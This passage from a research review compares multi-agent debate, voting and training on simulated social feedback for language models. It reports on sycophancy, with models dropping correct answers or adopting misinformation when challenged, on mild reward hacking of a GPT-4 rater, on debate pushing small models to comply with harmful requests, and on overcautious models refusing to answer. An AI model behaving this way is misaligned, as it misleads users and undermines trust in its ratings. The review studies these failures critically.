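Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, try two ways of making debate more likely to reach the right answer. The first is to start with more varied answers. The model writes ten answers, and a program picks the five that differ most from one another. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B.

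This selection also discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. Five answers picked at random would include three or four right ones on average. The varied selection takes all three wrong answers and may leave the right one without a majority. This may explain why varied starts alone did worse than a vote on the full MMLU (74.3% against 76.4% with Qwen, and 68.7% against 71.1% with Llama), although they beat the vote on most of the other tests.

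The second change is to have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, so that its peers can give more weight to confident answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that this raises an agent's belief in the right answer on average, if confident answers are more likely to be right. The agent in the earlier example has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, and its four peers are each right 60% of the time. If its peers' right answers are confident enough to count double, its expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to about 65%. If their wrong answers count double instead, it falls to about 54%.

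Untrained models may not meet this condition, since the Qwen agents that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train agents to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence that other agents stated.

With both changes, Qwen scored 93.2% on GSM8K and 36.1% on GPQA, against 90.8% and 33.5% for a vote. But the vote counted only five answers from an untrained model, while a five-round debate produces at least 25 from a trained one. A better control is a debate that has the same varied starts but uses training that rewarded only correct answers. Compared with that control, adding the confidence reward raised average accuracy on the six main tests by about 2 points with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama. So stating confidence probably helps, but much of the lead over the vote could come from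 the training and the additional answers.

### Criticism addressed to one agent

In plain debate, no agent has the job of finding the mistake in a particular answer. TrueMAD, the method in *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026), gives every agent this job. Before each revision, each agent writes to every other agent about the recipient's reasoning. The sender may defend a step, point out an error or ask a question, and the recipient decides what to do with the message.

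The test used four agents running on Qwen3-30B over five rounds. Individual agents' final accuracy rose from 29.8% with plain debate to 35.4% on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, and from 54.1% to 58.0% on GPQA. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it rose from 77.9% to 79.3%. The average gain was 3.6 points, and about twice that on questions that at least half the agents initially answered wrong.

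The agents also became better at deciding when to change their answers. In plain debate on AIME, they abandoned right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. With targeted advice, they were about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. When only one of the four agents was right, the chance that more than one would be right in the next round rose from 25% to 55%.

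The messages raise the number of model calls per question from 20 in plain debate to 68 in TrueMAD, because the four agents write 12 messages in total before each of four revisions. Bao and colleagues therefore tested two controls that used the same number of extra calls. In one, the agents received general notes on the group's answers, and in the other, each agent criticised its own answer three times. TrueMAD beat these by 2.6 and 3.2 points on average, which suggests that directing the advice at a particular agent helps. Bao and colleagues did not compare TrueMAD with a vote among 68 independent answers.

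Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, change the agents' instructions instead. When agents echo one another rather than examine the arguments, a debate may need more rounds to reach a consensus. ConsensAgent revises the prompts during the debate based on how the agents have been interacting, which can reduce the repetition and save rounds. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, tried fixed mixes of agreeable and stubborn agents. Pitre and colleagues report higher accuracy than single-agent and multi-agent baselines on six reasoning benchmarks, using three models, without a loss of efficiency.

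### Debating only the doubtful questions

Many questions don't need a debate, and when an agent already has the right answer, debate can only change it to a wrong one. Yoa and colleagues therefore propose a system called LASE, in which one agent, the leader, answers first. The program then checks the probabilities the model assigned while writing its final answer. If any word in the answer had a low probability, or the model had spread its probability over many alternatives, the leader consults another agent. This agent challenges the answer, and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, it consults a supportive agent and possibly an expert, one at a time.

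These internal probabilities are more informative than the confidence that Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents stated. In 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems, the leader was right 85.5% of the time when every word had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when at least one word had a probability below 0.5.

Yoa and colleagues prove that the gain over the leader's own answers is at least the share of doubtful questions, times the chance that a consulted agent has a good answer, times the improvement from reading it. With 30% doubtful questions, a 50% chance and an improvement of 40 points, that minimum is 0.3 × 0.5 × 40, or 6 points. The proof assumes that consultation does no harm on average when the other agents have nothing useful to offer. The harmful flips in ordinary debates are a reason to doubt this, although here the leader consults others only about answers it is unsure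 of.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, LASE scored 87.2% on MATH-500 and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and plain debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. So LASE matched the vote with about a fifth of the tokens. When the researchers ran LASE five times and took a vote, it scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, 1.6 points more than the ordinary vote with a similar number of tokens. To show that this gain comes from the consultation, they would also need to test a system that uses the same signs of doubt but responds by collecting more independent answers.

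### Voting or reaching agreement

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules for settling on a group's answer, using three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles. Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers. The consensus rules ended the discussion once more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed.

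Consensus did better on tests of knowledge, by 2.3 points on MMLU, 4.9 on MMLU-Pro and 1.3 on GPQA. Voting did better on reasoning tests by an average of 13.2 points, but its lead varied widely, from 26.4 points on MuSR (murder mysteries) and 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) to only 0.2 on StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning). But consensus did better on the SQuAD questions that the text didn't answer.

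Groups also talked for longer when they had to vote, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 for consensus, so some of the difference may come from the extra discussion. The agents voted after talking to each other, so these results don't show how accurate a vote among independent answers would be. In a separate test on StrategyQA, longer discussions before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, while adding agents slightly raised it.

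Voting can fail when agents are too agreeable. Under approval voting, where each agent may support as many answers as it likes, agents often approved all of them, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision. A judge can decide instead, but Kim and colleagues found that judge models rated less accurate models too highly, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

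### Mathematics and harmful requests

Yang and colleagues also compared voting with debate among copies of the same model, allowing each method 16 answers per problem. Debates used two agents for eight rounds, four agents for four rounds, or eight agents for two rounds. On MATH500, voting was more accurate for almost every model. On AIME, the best debates did better with small models, raising Qwen2.5-3B from 8.9% to 11.1% and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 2.2% to 4.4%. Each gain is little more than one problem in 60. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, voting was more accurate on AIME.

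They suggest that small models' answers to very hard problems vary so much that a vote often misses the right one, while agents that read the right answer may recognise it. When only one of four copies of Qwen2.5-3B had the right answer at first, debate still ended with it 64% of the time.

The pattern was different in safety tests, where models received harmful requests with no special instruction to be careful, and another model judged whether the final response was harmful. Revision made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to comply. When it revised alone, it changed from a safe response to a harmful one almost twice as often as the reverse. Debate among copies limited this effect, but of the four Qwen models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest was safer after debating than when it answered once. In two cases, all the 3-billion-parameter agents began with safe responses, but the group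 ended with a harmful one.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model asked to improve a refusal may try to make it more helpful, and that copies of the same model reinforce this tendency in each other. Groups of different models did better, usually becoming about as safe as their safest member. The pair of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B became safer than either model alone. Llama was the safest model on its own, but Qwen sometimes refused a request that Llama had accepted, and Llama then refused it too. On mathematics, the weaker models could rarely correct the stronger ones in this way.

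The researchers didn't compare discussion with a vote because they considered a vote poorly defined for this task, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement required discussion. They could have tested this by having a judge choose from the same number of independent responses by the same models. All the requests were harmful, so a group that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

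### Equal-budget votes and weaker comparisons

The table sorts these results by how demanding the comparison was.

| Change | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective debate, five runs and a vote (Yoa and colleagues) | Vote using a similar number of tokens | 1.6 points higher on MATH-500 |
| Debate among copies (Yang and colleagues) | Vote among as many answers | Slightly higher for small models on AIME, mostly lower elsewhere |
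| Mixed models on mathematics (Yang and colleagues) | Vote among the strongest model's answers | Lower |
| Varied starts and trained confidence (Zhu and colleagues) | Vote among five answers, a much smaller budget | Higher on most tests |
| Targeted advice (Bao and colleagues) | Plain debate, and debate with as many extra calls | 3.6 points higher, and 2.6 to 3.2 points higher |
| Hidden identities (Choi and colleagues) | Plain debate | Less deference to peers |

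Only selective debate beats a vote that uses a similar number of tokens, and its lead of eight correct answers on 500 problems could be due to chance. The gains on AIME are even smaller, and comparing debate with a vote over the same number of answers favours debate, because its agents use extra tokens to read one another's work. Targeted advice provides the best evidence that the content of the exchange matters, but it has not yet been compared with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

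## Can a model learn better behaviour from simulated social feedback?

In most of the methods so far, agents interact while they answer, but a model can also learn from such exchanges during training. In the first version, many agents commented on one another's answers. Later versions use a simulated user, a teacher that knows the answer, or a model that rates role-play.

### A society of 100 agents

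In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed Stable Alignment, an early method for training models on simulated social feedback. They placed 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid and asked them contentious questions, such as how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

One agent looks up its earlier answers to similar questions, then drafts a new answer. Nearby agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 for how well it fits "shared social values", described in their prompt as being harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, and give reasons for their ratings. The first agent then revises its draft and stores the new version in its memory, where it constrains later answers. Separate observer agents score the answer before and after the revision.

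The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 or 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. The learner was a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA that took no part in the society. It trained in three stages on 169,000 samples from the recorded exchanges.

In the imitation stage, the learner sees several answers to the same question. Training makes the highest-rated answer more probable and adds a penalty for each of the others:

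max(J_best − J_i + M(r_best − r_i), 0).

Here J measures how improbable an answer is under the learner, r is the answer's rating, and M is a constant. If M is 0.1 and the best answer is rated 7, the penalty for an answer rated 3 disappears only once its J is 0.4 higher than the best answer's. For an answer rated 6, a difference of 0.1 is enough. The penalty therefore pushes the learner furthest from the lowest-rated answers.

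In the self-critic stage, the learner practises writing the feedback the agents gave. In the realignment stage, it receives a question with a bad answer and writes both the criticism and a better answer. The table shows the effect of adding each stage. The first two columns give people's ratings of the answers from 1 to 10, and the last gives the percentage correct on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | TruthfulQA |
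| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5.49 | 2.52 | 30 |
| Imitation | 6.43 | 6.27 | 40 |
| Imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 | 47 |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 53 |
| ChatGPT | 7.72 | 8.43 | 60 |

The gain on adversarial questions is large, but the learner may not do as well against other kinds of attack. Each of these questions ends with a harmful answer, which is close to the format the learner practised in the realignment stage, so the score shows only that it learned to handle this particular attack.

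In a separate survey, 206 Americans rated the trained model's harmlessness at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for ChatGPT and 4.3 for a model trained only on the society's good answers. They also found it more engaging than ChatGPT.

It is less clear how much the simulated society contributed. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with data from a single agent that had no peers to learn from. On ordinary questions the learner then scored 7.22, so the society accounted for only 0.13 of the total gain of 1.86. Most of the improvement could have come from copying a much larger model. The society mattered more on a test with toxic prompts, where the score was 10.6 before training, 11.5 with the single agent and 13.7 with the full society.

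The feedback came from models far more capable than the learner, but nobody checked it against known answers. Liu and colleagues say that training without a separate reward model protects against reward hacking. The learner trains on a fixed record, so it can't search for new answers that fool the raters, but it can still pick up any bias in their ratings.

The evaluation did not measure sycophancy. TruthfulQA's questions target misconceptions, but they don't include a user who insists on one. The simulated society could even have encouraged agents to please their peers, because peers rated answers both for social values and for engagement, meaning how much they would like to keep talking to the agent. The simulation ran until the product of the two ratings stopped rising, and an agent could raise its engagement rating through flattery. However, the learner's training ranked answers by how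 well they fitted social values.

### Role-play with a model as rater

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B on whole conversations rather than single questions. Each task gives two characters a situation and private goals. In one, Sam wants to persuade Mia to join a trip after she has declined. GPT-4 wrote the training tasks, models played the characters, and GPT-4 rated how far each character achieved its goal on a scale of 0 to 10. Mistral 7B trained first on highly rated conversations between two copies of GPT-4, then on highly rated conversations of its own.

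GPT-4 rated how well Mistral achieved its goals on 90 new tasks. Mistral averaged 5.07 before training and 7.62 after, the same average GPT-4 gave itself in that role. People also rated the conversations for the 14 hardest tasks.

| Rater | Trained Mistral | GPT-4 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 5.71 | 5.89 | 0.18 |
| People | 4.29 | 5.25 | 0.96 |

GPT-4 rated both models higher than people did, by 0.64 for itself and by 1.42 for the trained Mistral. Wang and colleagues found that this gap grew during training. Mistral therefore partly learned to get higher ratings from GPT-4 without behaving better, which is a mild form of reward hacking. But its behaviour also improved, because people rated the trained Mistral above the untrained one, by about two points for how believable its character was.

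GPT-4 was a stronger model than the learner, but it was a worse judge of these conversations than the human raters it replaced. The study didn't measure sycophancy either, and the goal score can't be used to detect it. Sam achieves his goal whether he gets Mia to come along by flattering her or by giving her a good reason.

### Simulated users

Developers also train assistants by letting them talk to simulated users, because real users are slow and expensive. The simulated user is usually an ordinary assistant model told to play the part, which tends to make it unrealistically helpful. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Meta on τ-bench, a test in which an agent uses software tools to help a user. The same agent, running on GPT-5.5, completed 63.6% of tasks with real users and 82% to 84% when one of three leading models played the user.

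The researchers then trained their own nine-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and on people's reports of what they had been thinking. They also trained it to imitate 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing their requirements partway through or refusing to answer a clarifying question. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The researchers tested both groups with nine simulated users that hadn't been used in training. All nine were models, so the result doesn't show that agents trained this way would serve real people better.

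Adding a coaching model then raised the average to 31.1. After each reply, this model reads the simulated user's private reaction and writes a note on how the agent could have done better. Training then favours the parts of the reply that fit the note. These notes could teach an agent to please users as well as to help them. Phan and colleagues scored only task performance, so their results don't distinguish between these effects.

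In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants in the same way except for the user simulator, then tested them with real people. Giving role-playing simulators personas produced better assistants, but those assistants still did worse than one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages. Using a larger model to play the user didn't help.

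For sycophancy, the most worrying difference between real and simulated users is that simulated users flatter more. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models were more sycophantic than the people they talked to, but simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. People and models also drew each other into more flattery as a conversation went on, whereas a model talking to a simulated user became less sycophantic when the user became more so. An assistant trained with such users would get little practice in keeping a correct answer when someone is unhappy with it, and would rarely encounter the mutual flattery that develops with real people.

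### A teacher that knows the answer

The feedback is most reliable when its source can see the solution. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses such a source to train a model how to use feedback. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on children, where it means learning how to learn from other people.

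A student model tries to solve a problem, and a teacher model responds with guidance. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the student, so it need not be more capable, but its prompt contains the correct final answer or, for a programming task, the results of running the student's code on test cases. The student sees only the conversation.

The conversation ends when the student gives a correct answer or has used up its four turns. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, with a discount that makes a success one turn later worth only 0.7 times as much. The student has eight separate conversations about each problem, and training reinforces what it did in the better ones. The score for each conversation is

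(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight succeed, and we ignore the discount, the successful ones score about +1.7 and the others −0.6. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the student learns nothing from that problem. The teacher's help matters here because a student that could never solve the problem alone may solve it in some of the conversations.

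Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others, with up to ten turns for each. On the first turn, it did about as well as a version trained to solve the problems in one attempt. It then gained a lead that grew with each round of feedback, even when the other version had trained on four times as many attempts.

The skill carried over to new tasks. Students trained on mathematics made better use of feedback on programming problems, and vice versa. When users revealed mathematics problems piece by piece, the version trained on dialogues solved 69.9% of them, compared with 62.7% for the original model and 63.7% for the version trained on single attempts. With some extra training on asking questions, the student became over five times as likely to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete.

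In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of training to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a teacher's feedback, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test. The researchers found that the teacher gave away the solution in fewer than 1% of cases. They also trained a model to predict the teacher's criticism so that it could later correct itself without a teacher.

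Some of the improvement over several turns may come from repeated attempts rather than feedback. Klissarov and colleagues count a problem as solved once the student has answered it correctly on any turn, so the score cannot fall. A student that ignored its teacher and had an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt would solve 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the problems within four turns. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) tested this with separate student and teacher models on four kinds of reasoning task. Repeated attempts explained a large share of the gains, though the best outside teachers added a substantial amount. The student's ability to use feedback mattered more than which model was teaching.

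The models that Cook and colleagues compared had the same number of turns, so repeated attempts can't easily explain the whole advantage they found. They also measured the probability the student assigned to the correct answer after each of the teacher's messages. This probability rose over the conversation in a student trained on dialogues but showed no clear trend in the original model, so the training seems to have taught the student to use what the teacher wrote.

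### Accepting correction and deferring

In social meta-learning, the teacher gives feedback only after the student has made a mistake, so a student could learn to drop its answer at every objection without being penalised. The training therefore doesn't distinguish accepting a correction, where the student changes its answer because the objection gives it good reason to think the answer wrong, from deferring merely because someone objected.

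The same habit can be harmful with users. Suppose a model's first answers are right 70% of the time, and a user tells it, "I don't think that's right."

| Who objects | Chance that the answer is right after the objection |
| --- | --- |
| A teacher who objects only to wrong answers | 0% |
| A user who objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 21% |
| A user who objects to every answer | 70% |

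The model should give up its answer in the first two cases and keep it in the last, even though the words are identical. Training with only the first kind of critic doesn't require it to learn the difference. But the teacher also explains what is wrong, so a student might learn to follow the explanation, which would keep it from giving in to objections without one. Cook and colleagues' main experiments don't show which happens. They include no teacher who is wrong and don't measure sycophancy. Each conversation also stops at the first correct answer, so the student can't change a correct answer to a wrong one.

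*MulFeRL* (2026) tests a model trained with verbal feedback by giving it misleading feedback. Telling the model that a right answer was wrong, or a wrong answer right, consistently lowered its accuracy, as did a fully corrupted diagnosis of its mistakes. Accuracy fell less when the feedback was placed inside the model's reasoning than when it was added as a separate message. A model trained this way can therefore still be misled. Testing whether the training made it more deferential would require giving the untrained model the same false feedback.

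Models can respond badly to objections without any training on social feedback. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model by telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. A model that started with 40 right answers out of 100 and abandoned 30% of them would lose 12 and gain about 4. The paper concludes that the model treats the objection as an instruction to change its answer. That is plausible, but the two rates alone don't prove it, because they don't show how often wrong answers changed to other wrong ones.

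#### A direct test

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested whether learning to accept correction makes a model easier to mislead. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, creating a tree of possible conversations. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. A correct reply followed by two more correct replies would score 3.

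The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. They trained one version only on cases where it was right to accept the other agent's answer, another only on cases where it was right to resist, and a third on an equal mix. The accept-only version resembles a student in social meta-learning, because every correction it learned from was a good one. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B in per cent.

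| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8 | 73.1 → 40.1 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 85.8 | 65.2 → 55.7 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 15.1 | 43.9 → 43.5 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 22.7 | 73.2 → 73.4 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Accept-only training made the model much more likely to accept a false argument, and it didn't clearly improve its use of good corrections. The share of good corrections it accepted rose from 61.5% to 66.2%, but that increase is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, and two smaller models accepted slightly fewer good corrections after this training. In one example, the model had correctly answered that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931. When another agent insisted on 1998, the accept-only version apologised and agreed,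 while the balanced version kept its answer.

The accept-only version became steadier when the user only expressed doubt, losing 9.5 points instead of 33. Being easily persuaded by an argument therefore seems partly separate from giving in to displeasure, and testing only one could miss a problem with the other. Resist-only training overcorrected to the point that some versions refused to answer questions, which explains their low accuracy before anyone challenged them.

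The balanced version did best at both keeping right answers and accepting valid corrections. It also worked better with a weaker partner. After discussion, teams of Llama 70B and Llama 8B averaged 71.7% without this training and 74.2% when the larger model had received it. The models are now old, but the results are good evidence that a model needs practice with both good and bad objections.

Measuring only how often a model accepts valid corrections can make deference look like good judgment. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98.7% of valid corrections on MMLU-Pro, compared with 85.3% for GPT-4o, and describes the larger model as more stubborn. But the same Llama model often gave up correct answers when Kumarappan and Mujoo showed it scripted messages from peers, so its high acceptance rate may reflect compliance more than good judgment.

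*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) uses a more informative measure, comparing a model's score without guidance to its scores with good and with misleading guidance. For example, a model that scores 50 without guidance might score 65 with good guidance, a gain of 15 points, and 40 with misleading guidance, a loss of 10. The paper trains models on misleading guidance, rewarding them for succeeding anyway, then checks whether they still benefit from good guidance.

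Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at how a balanced Llama 8B decides when to change its answer. They could predict its decision 96% of the time from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. How confident the other agent sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities protects the model against confident but unsupported claims, but it also makes its judgment depend on its existing knowledge. If a user corrects it with a recent fact to which it assigns a low probability, it may reject the correction for the same reason that it rejects misinformation.

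## Does training on debates make a model more accurate?

If a model could learn from its own debates, a single copy might answer as well as the group did, without the need to run several agents. Usually, copies of a model first debate a set of questions. A program then labels each question with the answer that most copies end with, so nobody has to supply the correct answers. Training makes the model more likely to reason in ways that reach those answers.

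### How a group can teach itself

Condorcet's reasoning implies that this works only where the model tends to be right. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of three independent copies is correct 78% of the time. If it answers correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 35% of the time, and training pushes the model further towards the wrong answer.

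On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model starts at 55%. If training made it as accurate as the vote, it would score 57%. But if the developer repeated the process many times, the model would eventually get every question of the first kind right and every question of the second kind wrong, so its score would fall to 50%. This calculation leaves out a real model's ability to apply what it learns from one question to another.

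Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, include a debate in which the group's wrong answer would become a training label. The agents are asked how far Sophia can drive on a full tank. She has driven 100 miles and needs 4 gallons to refill her 12-gallon tank, so she gets 25 miles per gallon and can drive 300 miles. One agent gets this right, but the other two answer 48, and so does the group. Training would then treat the two wrong solutions as good examples and the correct one as a bad example. After the model had trained on many debates, all three copies answered 300, probably because most of the other labels were right.

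### Training towards the majority

Samanta and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, on four models with two to eight billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered each question, read one another's solutions and revised once. The researchers then trained the model on debates about 1,500 questions and tested it on 500 others from the same set.

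Training the model simply to imitate the majority's solutions helped little. It worked better to show the model pairs of solutions, one from the majority and one from the minority, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(β × [(gain in log-probability of the majority solution) − (gain in log-probability of the minority solution)]).

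Each gain is relative to the model before training, β is a constant such as 0.1, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the gap between the two gains widens. In practice, training widened the gap mainly by making minority solutions less likely.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after this training. The "Group" columns give the vote of three agents after a debate.

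| Model | MATH, alone | MATH, group | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2B | 7.7 → 23.5 | 32.4 → 42.6 | 23.0 → 43.9 | 49.6 → 58.5 |
| Llama 3B | 27.9 → 40.7 | 37.8 → 51.9 | 57.3 → 65.0 | 65.6 → 71.7 |
| Phi 4B | 34.6 → 34.6 | 44.4 → 46.7 | 67.3 → 76.9 | 79.6 → 84.7 |
| Llama 8B | 22.9 → 46.0 | 32.8 → 59.7 | 57.9 → 77.4 | 74.0 → 81.9 |

The model keeps most of the gain when it works alone. On both tests, a single trained copy of Llama 8B even did better than three untrained copies that debated.

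But the untrained models looked weaker than they are because answers were limited to 256 tokens, which cut many of them off. Doubling the limit raised an untrained Llama 3B from 32% to 61% on MATH, whereas training on debates from three mathematics sets raised it to 53% under the original limit. With the doubled limit, that training added only 6 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, though Qwen 2B still gained 16 points on MATH and 25 on GSM8K. The researchers estimate that at least 69% of the gains come from better reasoning rather than from finishing within the limit, but this is hard to reconcile with the results for Llama 3B.

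The claim that the training carries over to other subjects needs similar care. Samanta and colleagues highlight a gain of 16 points for Qwen 2B on the science questions in GPQA, but the model rose from under 1% to about 17%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Much of the gain probably came from learning to finish its answers and write them in the required form. Llama 3B's improvement from 53% to 64% on everyday knowledge is more convincing, and the researchers attribute about half of it to something other than formatting.

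#### Seeing peers' answers during training

In the full method, the training prompts include the peers' solutions from the debate. To test whether this matters, Samanta and colleagues also trained models on the same kind of pairs without those solutions. On MATH, a Llama 8B agent that had just read its peers' solutions was right 57.8% of the time if its training had included peers' solutions and 51.5% if it had not. When agents answered alone, those trained with peers' solutions were right less often (46.4%) than those trained without them (49.9%).

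Across eight combinations of model and test, training with peers' solutions raised accuracy after debate by an average of 2.3 points but lowered it by 0.4 when the model answered alone. So this part of the method teaches a model to debate but does little for a model working alone.

Training on debates may also teach conformity. The label is the answer most agents end up with, so an agent that copies its peers' most common answer will usually be rewarded, while an agent that is right against the majority counts as a bad example. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole gain for Llama 8B, because the accuracy of the group's final vote also rose, from 57.2% to 60.8%, and copying the majority wouldn't change the vote. After training, the share of GSM8K debates in which all three copies of Qwen 2B finally agreed rose from 13% to 43%, but more agreement doesn't by itself show better reasoning.

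### Would votes among independent answers have done as well?

A developer could skip the debate and take the label from a vote among independent answers. Samanta and colleagues compared labels from debates with labels from votes, using models working alone. One version trained on pairs of majority and minority answers from before any discussion, and another was rewarded for matching the majority's first answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

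| Test and model | Before training | Vote, pairs | Vote, reward | Debate, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Qwen 2B | 9.4 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 26.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3B | 40.2 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 52.7 |
| MATH, Phi 4B | 39.8 | 39.9 | 45.9 | 46.7 |
| MATH, Llama 8B | 36.0 | 39.7 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 2B | 26.4 | 42.3 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | 72.8 | 74.4 | 50.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K, Phi 4B | 76.4 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 83.7 |
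| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 67.8 | 80.7 | 54.3 | 86.0 |

Training on debates did better than training on pairs from a vote in every row. It beat the better of the two vote-based versions by about 3 points on average, with most of that lead coming from the Llama models. For Qwen 2B, rewarding the vote's answer worked slightly better than training on debates. However, that method was unstable and made both Llama models much worse on GSM8K.

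This is good evidence that debates can give a better training signal than the answers given before them, but the debates used more computation. The vote counted three answers per question, while a debate produces six, and the later three draw on the earlier ones. Training on debates took 0.7 to 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 for pairs from a vote. A vote among six or more independent answers would have given better labels on questions the model tends to get right, and training on those labels might have worked as well as training on debates.

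The training probably works mainly by making the model do more reliably, and more briefly, what it could already do some of the time, rather than by supplying better labels. In a sample of 742 problems, 68% of majority solutions and 28% of minority solutions were right, so the training often rewarded mistakes. Yet when the researchers replaced the group's answers with the true ones, the results were about the same. Llama 8B working alone reached 45.1% on MATH with true labels and 46.4% with the group's.

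### One trained model in place of three debaters

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) first tried to improve the debates themselves. They saw small models abandon correct answers for wrong ones that a peer stated confidently, and prefer longer explanations whether or not the reasoning was sound. They call the first behavior sycophancy and report an average rate above 28% in smaller models. However, an agent may also switch because it finds the wrong answer convincing.

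Their prompt, called Reflect-Critique-Refine, tells each agent to look for errors in its own reasoning, criticise the solutions of exactly two peers, and then update its answer. An agent that changes its answer has to give at least one step of reasoning that no agent has given before. This rule is meant to stop agents from copying one another, and the limit of two critiques keeps the text short.

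The debate ends when all agents agree or after a set number of rounds, in which case the majority's answer counts. The model then practises on the same questions alone. It writes eight answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward of

2 × (1 if it matches the group's answer, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (score for format) + 0.5 × e^(−length/120).

A well-formatted answer of 120 tokens gets about 2.7 points if it matches the group and 0.7 if it doesn't. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The trained model then replaces its older version in the next debates.

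Six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters went through one round of this. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Original model | Debate of three agents | Trained model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 80.8 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| GSM-Plus (altered versions of GSM8K problems) | 57.6 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| MATH | 57.0 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
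| GPQA | 29.2 | 30.9 | 32.4 |

On average, the trained model did at least as well alone as three debating agents had before training. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K, also below the debate's score. The gains carried over to other tasks, where Srivastava and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.8 points.

The comparison doesn't show how much the debates contributed, because the baselines are the untrained model and a debate among untrained models. The reward depends only on the group's final answer, not on the arguments that led to it. If a vote among independent answers usually picks the same answer as the debate, training on the vote would be almost the same and take less compute.

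Further rounds of training brought small gains or lowered accuracy. Models with fewer than three billion parameters lost accuracy after the second round. Srivastava and colleagues attributed this to the models drifting too far from their original versions, and they recovered up to 76% of the loss by making the models' answers less random. Samanta and colleagues found small gains from further rounds. The accuracy of Llama 8B working alone on MATH rose from 22.9% to 44.5% in the first round, but only to 44.9% by the end of the third.

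### Practice at settling disagreements

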